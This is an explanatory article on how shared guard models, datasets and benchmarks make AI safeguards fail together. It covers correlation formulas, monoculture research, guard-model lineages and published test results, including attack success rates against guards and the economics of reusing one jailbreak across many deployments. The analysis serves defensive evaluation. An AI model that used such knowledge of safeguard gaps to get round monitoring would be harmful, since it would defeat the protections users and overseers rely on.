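# Shared safety classifiers, guardrails and training data as a common point of failure in AI systems

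## What safety components AI systems share, and what a common failure is

Safety components are the parts of an AI system meant to stop it from producing harmful output. Chatbots and writing assistants are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer what a user types. Developers place filters and classifiers around the model and train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, sorts these safeguards by whether they act while developers are building the model or while people are using it. No safeguard works reliably alone, and the review suggests that preventing certain harms may take several at once, an approach called defence-in-depth.

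Anyone can reuse many of these safety components. Companies publish classifiers for download, and researchers publish collections of harmful requests, tests and defence methods, so two products with quite different language models can depend on the same component. This sharing spreads blind spots, because a request that gets past a shared component gets past it in every product that uses it. Sharing also makes safety claims checkable, because outsiders can compare two systems only if both were given the same test.

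### One request through a deployed system

When a parent asks a health app how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child, the first check is usually an input filter. This is an automatic check that takes little compute, such as a list of banned words or a test for unusual text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built a filter of the second kind for their experiments on combining safeguards. It flags a prompt when the language model assigns a stretch of its text too low a probability, so ordinary questions pass easily.

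The next component is the guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It is usually a fine-tuned language model, meaning a finished general model that its developers trained further on a narrow task. *llama-guard-3-8b*, a product page from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a typical one. It outputs a short text with the verdict and, for an unsafe item, the content categories it violates. A guard model never answers the parent's question. The application decides what to do with the label, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers' report on another open guard model, lists the usual choices: allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it.

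If the label is "safe", the prompt reaches the language model, which has its own protection in the form of refusal training. This teaches the model to decline harmful requests, typically through examples of good refusals and ratings from human reviewers. The protection is uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. The report mentions one initiative that collected from the public over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and it describes success rates as falling but still relatively high.

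Finally, an output check examines the reply before the parent can read it. This is often the same guard model run a second time, which is useful because a veiled question can draw an openly harmful answer.

A guardrail stack is a set of safeguards around one model, and not every product has every kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says some deployments screen both what goes into the model and what comes out, while the first release of HaloGuard checks only prompts. Systems that take actions can also have limits on what the model may do in a multi-step task, which *Protect* (2025), a paper on guardrails for businesses, adds to its checks. *Protect* also warns that chaining many checks slows an application down. Speed matters because every message passes through the guard, as *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, points out. A company that needs to keep its application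 fast therefore has good reason to use one well-regarded guard model for everything.

### Where datasets, benchmarks and graders come in

Datasets shape the system before the parent asks a question. Developers use examples of refusals to train the language model, labelled prompts to train the guard, and often a sample of ordinary requests to set the point at which a filter starts blocking. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned each adjustable filter in their stack to block 1% of a set of 805 general instructions. A different set would have given a different cut-off.

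After that, people use benchmarks to measure how good the result is. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts from a public benchmark called JailbreakBench, and 400 more prompts from another, OR-Bench, to measure false refusals. A false refusal happens when a system blocks or refuses a harmless request. The parent's request would be an example if the guard blocked it for having "dangerous" and "child" in one sentence. For harmful prompts, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful output past the safeguards under test.

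Researchers often have thousands of answers to sort, so they mostly use a grader, a model that decides whether a tested system's answer counts as harmful. The grader can be wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the reliability of theirs and had people rule on selected cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test themselves, cites evidence that a model acting as judge is biased towards models that resemble it.

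Training data and benchmarks are not in use when the parent presses "send", but mistakes in them still affect the live system. Datasets carry the labelling policy of the people who collected them, as *HaloGuard 1.0* notes, so a guard trained on someone else's data learns their definition of harm. Test items can also be mislabelled. HaloGuard's developers reviewed their model's remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent missed harms were mistakes in the benchmarks. That conclusion favours their model, but if they are even partly right, the same wrong labels distort every guard tuned to score well on those benchmarks.

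### Three degrees of sharing

The theory of algorithmic monoculture comes from research on hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to similar but not identical systems. The wider sense suits safety tools better, so monoculture here means wide reliance on one component, or on components so alike that they fail together.

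AI systems share safety components most closely when they use an identical one. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a service that sits between users and AI models and runs one guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, on both prompts and replies. The company said it planned to add other guard models. Its documentation lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the providers whose models can be used with the service. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has described a similar arrangement in which one guard model filtered the answers of every language model available through one of its functions. Cloudflare advertises the uniformity as a benefit, which it is for a customer who wants a single policy everywhere. Two copies of a guard with the same settings should label the same text the same way, but copies with different settings may not. *Towards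 foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes the same kind of point about insurers, that using a common model does not by itself establish that their decisions are identical.

Components are more loosely tied when one derives from another. Developers build a guard by fine-tuning an existing model or by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the concern that distillation silently passes the large model's exploitable defects to every model trained to imitate it. The paper proposes measuring how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a whole pool of models. This is a better measure than the number of vendors because, as the insurance paper also argues, buying from several vendors does not spread the risk that comes from a shared underlying model.

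The third degree covers separate components that developers trained or tuned on the same data. This overlap isn't visible in the products' names or architecture. Two teams can start from unrelated models, train on the same public collection of labelled prompts, and end up with guards that share a gap.

The effect may not weaken steadily from one degree of sharing to the next. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same individuals across three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing a pretrained base model gave mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted it. Training a small classifier on top of the unchanged base model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning the whole model did. These were small experiments with 2022 models, and the base-model tests compared systems doing different tasks, so the two findings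 are not directly comparable. Still, they are a reason not to assume that sharing only training data is harmless.

### Ten applications behind one guard

Engineers have long had terms for parts that fail together, but the definitions vary. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *common mode failure* (2014) as the failure of two or more systems in the same manner due to a single event or cause. Its entry *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of items that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. *Common mode failures* (2024) drops the single cause and requires only that the items fail in the same manner. The 2014 definition is the useful one for AI safeguards, where a common-mode failure means that several systems fail at once through one shared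 cause. A request can also get past several systems simply because it is hard to judge, and replacing a shared part would not help with that.

Ten companies might each run an application on a different language model, with all ten applications behind the same guard model. The guard model checks both prompts and replies. Each language model has its own developer and refusal training. Either the guard model or the language model can block a request, and neither can override the other's block.

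Using different models limits the damage when one fails. If one provider has an outage, ships a bad update or has an unusual weakness, only one of the ten applications is affected. The same is true if one language model refuses harmless questions, such as those about chemistry homework. A fault in the shared guard can affect several applications at once, and how many depends on how the guard fails.

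Suppose someone asks for help with a fraud in wording that the guard labels safe. All ten copies give the same label, so the request reaches all ten models. If seven refuse and three comply, the guard then checks the three replies and may catch one that is more explicit than the request. But if the guard's training left out a whole category of harm, the output check will probably miss the replies too, because the same component checks both input and output. Harmful text then gets out of three applications. For it to get out of all ten, the refusal training of all ten models would have to fail on the same request, and how likely that is depends on what their training has in common. The models' differences therefore limit the damage from a shared miss, but each application has still lost one of its two kinds of protection against this request, and those with the most compliant models have none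 left.

A shared guard may block a harmless request in every app that uses it. If the guard labels the parent's paracetamol question unsafe, none of the ten language models receives it, even though all ten might have answered it carefully and correctly. If the parent tries another of these apps, they will get the same refusal. Bommasani and colleagues call the equivalent in hiring a systemic failure, in which a person gets the bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with.

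In HaloGuard's published results, the smaller version missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones across seven benchmarks. If ten applications used that guard, they would all refuse the same 43 of every 1,000 harmless prompts like those in the tests. If they used ten guards with the same error rate but unrelated errors, each would still refuse about 43, but mostly different ones, so a user refused by one application could usually get an answer from another. The real number is likely to be lower because benchmark prompts are more borderline than everyday ones, but applications sharing a guard would still refuse the same prompts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Ten companies that choose the same guard may therefore lose no accuracy, but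 their users can no longer get a different decision by trying another of the ten.

In this arrangement, the differences between the ten models help against misses but not false refusals, because a model can still refuse a request that the guard passes but never receives one that the guard blocks. Misses are not necessarily the smaller problem, though. The parent gives up after one refusal, while an attacker keeps looking for a gap, and a gap found in one application also gets past the guard in the other nine.

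Whether users run into the gap can depend on their language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how guards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) respond to instructions in languages other than English. Open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to block too much. The guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. An English-only evaluation showed neither problem. If all ten companies relied on the same English benchmark to choose their guard, they could all get good test results even if the guard blocked too much or too little in, for example, Swahili.

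The guard is software, usually hosted on someone's servers, so the last kind of common failure is an outage or a compromise rather than an error in judging content. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen et al., 2024) separates safety, which concerns harmful outputs and misuse, from security, which concerns threats such as hacking and denial-of-service attacks. A security failure in a shared guard can also become a safety failure. If the guard's host has an outage, applications designed to stop without it all stop together, even if their language models still work. Applications designed to continue without it all rely on refusal training alone at the same time. A compromise could be worse than an outage, since a guard that someone has tampered with can keep returning plausible labels while letting chosen requests through.

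The usual remedy is a backup. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, distinguishes a single point of failure from correlated losses and from risks that arise when systems interact. It reports that most application developers keep a second model provider ready, so that one provider's failure would not take down every application. In the example, this protects against the failure of a language model but not of the guard, because the backup model sits behind the same guard. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when financial firms build on the same few external models, a single firm cannot see the shared dependency or remove it with its own controls. Similarly, each of the ten companies could test its own recovery plan thoroughly and still not know that the other nine depend on the same server.

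## How to calculate the risk of failing together

Two safeguards that see the same attack can both miss it by coincidence or because they share a weakness, and one formula covers both cases. Write p₁ and p₂ for their miss rates, the share of attacks that each lets through on its own. Write ρ for the error correlation, a number that is 0 when the two fail independently and positive when they fail together more often than chance. The share of attacks that gets past both is then:

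joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term multiplies the two probabilities, as is usual for independent events. The second term adds the overlap from the correlation. The square root in that term is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how far an outcome typically is from its average. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply the formula to pairs of safeguards around one model. They note that it is exact for yes-or-no outcomes, so it holds however the safeguards work.

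If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both, or 25 in every 10,000. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 to the joint miss rate, which rises to about 2.6%, or roughly 260 in 10,000. That is about ten times as many, although each safeguard still misses 5% when tested alone. If ρ is 1, the joint miss rate is 5% and the second safeguard adds nothing.

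At ρ = 0.5, the second safeguard is still worth having because it roughly halves the number of attacks that get through, but an independent one would reduce that number twentyfold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours defence-in-depth over searching for one extremely dependable technique. How much protection the extra layers add depends on how correlated their failures are.

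The formula assumes that both safeguards judge the same text, but real guardrails run in sequence, and one component may alter the prompt before the next sees it. Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of safeguards, because the highest possible ρ depends on their miss rates. If one safeguard misses 5% of attacks and the other 20%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.46, even if the second misses everything the first does. ρ also depends on the set of attacks used to measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a property they all share can defeat the whole set with the effort needed to defeat one.

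Adding more copies of a safeguard soon stops helping. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about AI monitors built on the same foundation model. If N monitors give equally noisy readings and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is r + (1−r)/N times that of one monitor. With r = 0.5, ten monitors reduce the variance to 55% of one monitor's, and a thousand reduce it only to about 50%. The paper calls this lower limit a detection floor and recommends monitors that observe different things.

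### From two safeguards to a hundred deployments

Suppose 100 companies each run a deployment that fails on 2% of attacks. An attack gets into two of the deployments on average, whether or not their failures are correlated, but correlation changes the spread around that average. If the failures of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the number that fail is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + 99ρ). The standard deviation is 1.4 if failures are independent (ρ = 0) and 14 if the deployments always fail together (ρ = 1). Even ρ = 0.1 gives 4.6, more than three times the independent figure.

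| 100 deployments, each failing on 2% of attacks | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average number an attack gets into | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 14 |
| Attacks that get into none | 13% | 98% |
| Attacks that get into ten or more | about 0.003% | 2% |
| Attacks that get into all 100 | practically never | 2% |

An industry average would be the same in both columns. But with identical deployments, one attack in 50 gets into all 100 and the rest get into none. That is much worse if harm grows faster than the number of systems affected, for example because engineers can repair two applications in an afternoon but not a hundred, or because users have no working alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this risk for the models themselves. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single vulnerability can cause failures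 in several sectors at once.

Whether independent guards are safer than identical ones depends on the harm. In the table, 87% of attacks get into at least one of the independent deployments, compared with 2% for the identical ones. If the danger is that someone obtains instructions for making a toxin, a single leak is enough, and a hundred different guards give that person a hundred separate chances. Identical guards are the bigger worry when an attack makes AI agents send money to a criminal, because the damage depends on how many agents the attack reaches.

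### What an attacker saves

The calculation so far treats attacks as if they arrived at random. Real attackers try again after a failure, and they reuse whatever works. Suppose each new attempt has a 2% chance of getting past a given guard, so an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. Getting into all 100 independent deployments would take about 5,000 attempts. If the deployments are identical, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a gap and 99 more to use it everywhere else, which is about 1.5 attempts per deployment.

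Sharing a guard changes which attacks are worth looking for. A search that costs £1,000 isn't worthwhile for a single target worth £100 to the attacker, but it is when the same guard protects 100 such targets. More people will then search for longer, and the shared guard's 2% failure rate is likely to rise. The average therefore stays the same only if attackers don't respond to the sharing. Defenders can pool their effort too, since one repair to a shared guard closes the gap in all 100 deployments. The outcome therefore also depends on which side finds the gap first.

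### Why separate companies choose the same tool

Against a fixed set of attacks, a company's expected failure rate is 2% whichever guard the other 99 use. Sharing a guard adds risk only for the 100 companies as a group, so no single company has much reason to pay for a different one. The one benefit to the company itself is that attacks designed for the common guard may not work on an unusual one.

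Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a stronger result for hiring, in which the firms themselves end up worse off. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

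If both firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second to hire gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. If it had its own evaluator, it would get the top remaining candidate in a separate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill, which can take the second name on its list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Meeting again gives a better second hire on average if the ranking model meets a certain condition, which they show some natural models do.

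Firms still use the shared algorithm, because a firm that goes back to its human evaluator faces a rival that has the more accurate algorithm and often hires the best candidate first. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under their conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both used human evaluators. Earlier warnings about monoculture relied on shocks, such as a pest that destroys a field planted with a single crop, but this loss can occur without one.

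This result applies only partly to safety tools. The loss arises because two firms cannot hire the same person, and guard models don't compete for prompts. Each company's sensible choice can still leave the whole group worse off. The older worry about shocks applies to guards more directly, because a new jailbreak is a shock to everyone who uses the same guard model.

### Do shared parts make the same cases fail?

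Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the loss to the firms, while Bommasani and colleagues studied cases where every firm rejects the same person, which they call outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail the same people.

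For the two safeguards that each miss 5% of attacks, ρ = 0.5 gives a ratio of 2.6% to 0.25%, or about 10.5. At miss rates of 20%, the same ρ gives a ratio of only 3. The ratio can therefore look alarming for accurate systems and mild for poor ones at the same correlation, so it is best read alongside the joint miss rate.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: systems that share components such as training data or a base model will fail the same people more often. In their experiments, models trained on one common sample generally shared more failures than models trained on separate samples of the same size from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the extra shared failures. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model, which makes the counts unstable. The overlap was also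 larger for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to what chance predicts, so comparing average results by group could miss it.

The results for shared base models were mixed. In the image experiments, classifiers trained from scratch failed together more than classifiers built on a shared base model, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that the base model's much larger training set kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the small dataset that all the classifiers used.

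*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in experiments with AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside finance, but if it does, buying models from different providers would not reliably make their errors independent.

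*Monoculture Robust Learning* gives a mathematical reason why shared data can matter even when the models differ. It studies the conjunctive error, which is the chance that every one of several models gets a particular case wrong. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare type, and a training set contains 1,000 random examples. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of that type. Models trained on it would then have nothing to learn the type from, and training more of them with different random settings would not help. The training set needs about 4,600 examples to bring that chance below 1%. Different random settings do help when the data contain the necessary information and only some training runs fail to use it.

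### The critics' case

Raghavan later became one of the sceptics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its opponents suppose. Its main example is again hiring, and it first disputes the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though they may not be the same ten.

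Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this argument depends on a fixed number of places. Their counterexample is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people. Safeguards are more like the awards, because guards have no quota of prompts to allow, and blocking one harmless question doesn't free up a place for another. The defence of monoculture in hiring therefore does little to justify giving a user the same false refusal everywhere.

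Hedden and Raghavan also respond to the worry that a shared algorithm loses information. Several independent judges together know more than one judge does, but a designer can combine their judgments into a single algorithm, called an ensemble, and give it to everyone. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble made better selections than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm made the worst. They acknowledge that building such an ensemble may be impractical.

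A safeguard ensemble would run several guard models on every message and combine their verdicts. It could be harder to fool, since an attacker would have to change several verdicts instead of one. But it would not remove the worst case, in which one attack gets into all 100 deployments that share it. If the ensemble lowered the miss rate from 2% to 0.5%, an attack would get into 0.5 deployments on average, and one attack in 200 would still get into all 100. The ensemble would also be considerably slower than a single model.

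In hiring, competition limits the damage because a firm gains by using different information to find good candidates whom everyone else has overlooked. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a bounded loss and no grave risk in a hiring market, but leaves other models of monoculture open. But a company with an unusual guard gains no comparable advantage, apart from avoiding some attacks designed for the common one.

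The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a monoculture can stop learning. They simulated people who choose between two options of unknown quality and always pick whichever has done better so far. When everyone shares one record, a run of bad luck can put them all off the better option permanently. Separate records make this less likely. A shared guard could similarly block a certain kind of harmless question in every application, so that nobody collects evidence that the answers would have been safe.

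### Hard cases and the choice of a baseline

Systems can fail together without sharing anything. Engineers learned this from programs that separate teams write for the same task to protect against bugs. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits this main insight to Eckhardt and Lee. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood similarly explained joint failures in redundant systems by how a component's chance of failing varies between operating environments.

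Two guard models with different developers, data and base models can still fail together because some attacks are harder for both. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each guard misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each guard misses 41% of those. Suppose also that the guards fail independently within each group. Each guard then misses 5% of attacks overall, and both miss the same attack at a rate of 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks, and it corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.3 between their misses. In general, the joint miss rate of two such guards is p² plus the variance of the miss probability across attacks, where p is each guard's overall miss rate.

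A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw, and a reason not to promise too much from diversity. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed research on separately designed programs and found clear evidence that a second design adds some reliability, but no agreement about how much.

To separate failures caused by shared flaws from those caused by hard questions, researchers need a baseline, an estimate of how often systems would fail together if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of baseline. The simplest baseline uses accuracy alone. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. Anything above that counts as excess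 agreement.

Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, using a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to two sets of exam results, one from 72 language models and the other from 451. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean earlier studies mistook hard questions for monoculture, but a second experiment suggests another explanation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them became indistinguishable from noise. As they added models from other companies, the correlations between the OpenAI models reappeared. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model in the sample has the same flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. Monoculture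 is therefore hardest to measure where it is most widespread. Jo and colleagues also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement.

If ten guards descend from one model and all miss attacks written in Swahili, a baseline fitted to those ten would classify Swahili attacks as difficult and hide the gap the guards share. Adding an unrelated guard that catches these attacks would expose the gap. In one of their analyses, Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this problem by estimating difficulty from how often each harmful request succeeded with no safeguard in place. Much of the correlation between their safeguards then disappeared.

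Jo and colleagues recommend testing a varied set of models and questions, deciding in advance what the baseline may explain, and comparing several reasonable baselines. When the baselines disagree, researchers should find out why. In the larger set of exam results, the models formed clusters that matched their developers and model families better than they matched any academic subject, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present. They could not decide whether the smaller set showed monoculture.

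The right baseline depends on the decision. Estimating how many attacks will get past two guards doesn't require one, because the joint miss rate already includes misses caused by hard attacks and by shared flaws. A baseline is needed when deciding whether to replace one of the guards, since a new guard would probably miss many of the hard attacks too.

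## Guard models: how they work and which derive from one another

Most open guard models follow one design, and their developers started from a small number of base models and public datasets, so a company that replaces its guard model may end up with one closely related to the old one.

### From policy to verdict

A guard model reads a policy and the conversation to check as a single text. The policy lists the harm categories and describes what falls under each. The conversation is either the user's message alone or the message with the reply. If the message asks how to empty someone else's bank account, the guard might output "unsafe" and the code for fraud. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces this design to Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023 with six harm categories, and describes the best-known guards since then as following the same template.

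A guard model's verdict can be turned into a score, because a language model calculates a probability for every candidate token (a word or part of a word) before writing each one. The score is the probability of "unsafe" at the point where the verdict begins. If "unsafe" has 40% and "safe" has 60%, the guard will normally write "safe", but a more cautious company can set its threshold at 30% and block the same message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also wrongly blocks more harmless ones.

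*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that there is no clear evidence that these scores are calibrated. If they were calibrated, about 40% of the messages that score 40% would be harmful. Some hosted services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, gave Kang and colleagues no explicit score.

Two companies that run copies of the same guard at different thresholds don't have independent protection. Both copies calculate the same score for a message, so the stricter copy misses fewer harmful messages, but the looser one misses all of those too.

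The standard design is slow because the guard writes its verdict token by token. It may also need more training to apply a new policy. Stepanov and Smechov's guard, Opir, instead reads the text and the candidate labels together and scores all the labels at once. Its smallest version typically takes less than 10 milliseconds. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained a guard to write out its reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer but lets a person check the reasoning. The training data for both guards included material that earlier guards had used.

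### Lines of descent

The table follows Stepanov and Smechov's review where possible. That review is second-hand, so each guard's own documentation is the better source for any detail that matters to a purchase.

| Guard (developer) | Year | Base model | Safety training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam (Peking University) | 2023 | LLaMA 7B | BeaverTails |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Meta's collection, six categories |
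| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Meta's collection, more categories |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, with a smaller 1B version | Meta's collection |
| Aegis Guard (NVIDIA) | 2024 | Llama Guard | Aegis dataset, 13 categories |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix, 92,000 examples |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | Gemma 2 | Google's collection |
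| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2024 | Granite | IBM's collection |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis 2.0 |
| PolyGuard (academic researchers) | 2025 | Qwen models, among others | PolyGuardMix, which builds on WildGuardMix |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta's collection |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba's collection |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI's collection |

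Seven of the 13 guards derive from Meta's language models. Aegis Guard has the closest tie, because NVIDIA made it by adjusting Llama Guard itself with a method that changes only a small part of a model. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis Guard therefore behaves much like Llama Guard, but the evidence is a handful of sample outputs. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the two guards' scores were far apart. On messaging platforms, Llama Guard flagged 23% of unsafe items, while the lenient and strict versions of Aegis Guard flagged 49% and 71%.

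The two findings can both be right. Aegis Guard might catch everything Llama Guard catches and more, in which case Llama Guard would also miss everything Aegis Guard misses. Separate scores for each guard can't show whether this is true.

Guard models can also derive from one another through their training data. Stepanov and Smechov report that PolyGuard's developers extended WildGuard's training data to 17 languages, that the software company ServiceNow used the same data for its AprielGuard, and that Opir was trained on a portion of it. Liu and colleagues combined WildGuard's data with the Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat collections. A company that switches from WildGuard to a Qwen-based PolyGuard therefore gets a guard with a different developer and base model but much of the same training data. Where the last column names only a company, it doesn't show how much the guard's training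 data overlap with those of other guards.

### Who uses them

Little is known about how many applications run each guard. Sites that host open models publish download counts, but these are a poor measure of use, since an automated test can download a guard hundreds of times and a large company can download it once for a product with millions of users.

Platforms with a built-in guard provide better evidence of sharing. Cloudflare's gateway and Snowflake's filtered function, both described earlier, each put one guard model behind many customers' applications. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI run guards as hosted services, so all the customers of one service depend on the same component. This shows that sharing happens, but without customer numbers, nobody outside these companies can say how common it is or what share of the world's chatbots a gap in Llama Guard 3 would affect.

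### What guards get wrong when tested side by side

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on their benchmark GuardSet-X, which they also distribute as PolyGuard, though it is unrelated to the guard of that name in the table. They collected more than 150 policy documents, from platform rules to the EU's AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 safety rules in eight domains, including finance, law and education. Language models with weak safeguards then wrote examples that break a rule, along with safe counterparts on the same topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe.

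On social media content, the guards flagged 48% of unsafe items on average, but they did worse in some specialised fields. In law, Llama Guard flagged 6% of unsafe items, while the smaller Granite Guardian flagged 74%. Some of this is due to scope. OpenAI's developers designed its older text moderation service around hate, violence, harassment, sexual content and self-harm, and it flagged nothing in finance or law.

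Some categories were hard for nearly all the guards. Kang and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct; a perfect guard scores 1. On Instagram's rules, the 19 guards averaged 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for impersonation. With an average that low, most of them must have done badly on impersonation, whatever their base model.

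Professional jargon may be another common weakness. In finance, a "haircut" is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and a guard that has not learned the term can misclassify a request for ways to hide large haircuts as harmless. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, trained a guard on financial, medical and legal examples and report that it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. They wrote the test themselves, though experts annotated it, and some labels in their dataset are debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting (betting on every outcome at different bookmakers to lock in a profit) is labelled harmful, although the practice isn't always illegal, according to the explanation beside it.

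Kang and colleagues' conclusion that small guards can be as good as large ones looks doubtful. They inferred it from the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 outscoring the 8B version, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423. But the 1B version's scores are close to 0.5 in every domain, and they imply that only about half of its flags were correct. Random guessing would do as well on a test where half the items are unsafe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on different material and found the opposite order, with the 1B version scoring 48 out of 100 on prompts and the 8B version scoring 73.

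The guards differed more under attack. Kang and colleagues chose the five most advanced guards, took unsafe items that all five had flagged, and added text meant to mislead them. The attack success rate was 93% against the larger Granite Guardian, 78% against MD-Judge 2 (a guard from the research group OpenSafetyLab), 68% against the strict Aegis Guard, 65% against a guard that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 20% against WildGuard.

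These rates set some limits on how often the guards failed together. At least 70% of the attacks must have got past both Granite Guardian and MD-Judge 2, because their individual rates were 93% and 78%. The share that got past all five is between 0% and 20%. It would be about 6% if the guards failed independently, and 20% if every attack that got past WildGuard also got past the other four. The difference matters to a company choosing a second guard, but the published averages are consistent with both figures.

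No published study appears to measure how often two guard models miss the same inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measured joint errors between checks on AI agents' actions. The study it names as its closest predecessor tested seven safeguards around one model, but only one was a safety classifier, so it couldn't compare guard models with each other. Measuring how often guard models miss the same inputs may not require new experiments, because Kang and colleagues must have had all five guards' verdicts on the same items to pick out those that all five had flagged.

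### Old versions and changing models

A guard stays in an application until someone replaces it, even after its developer has released a better one. Cloudflare described its gateway as running Llama Guard 3, and Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. How many applications still run older versions is unknown, but public test results give anyone an idea of what those versions miss. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth. For misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692.

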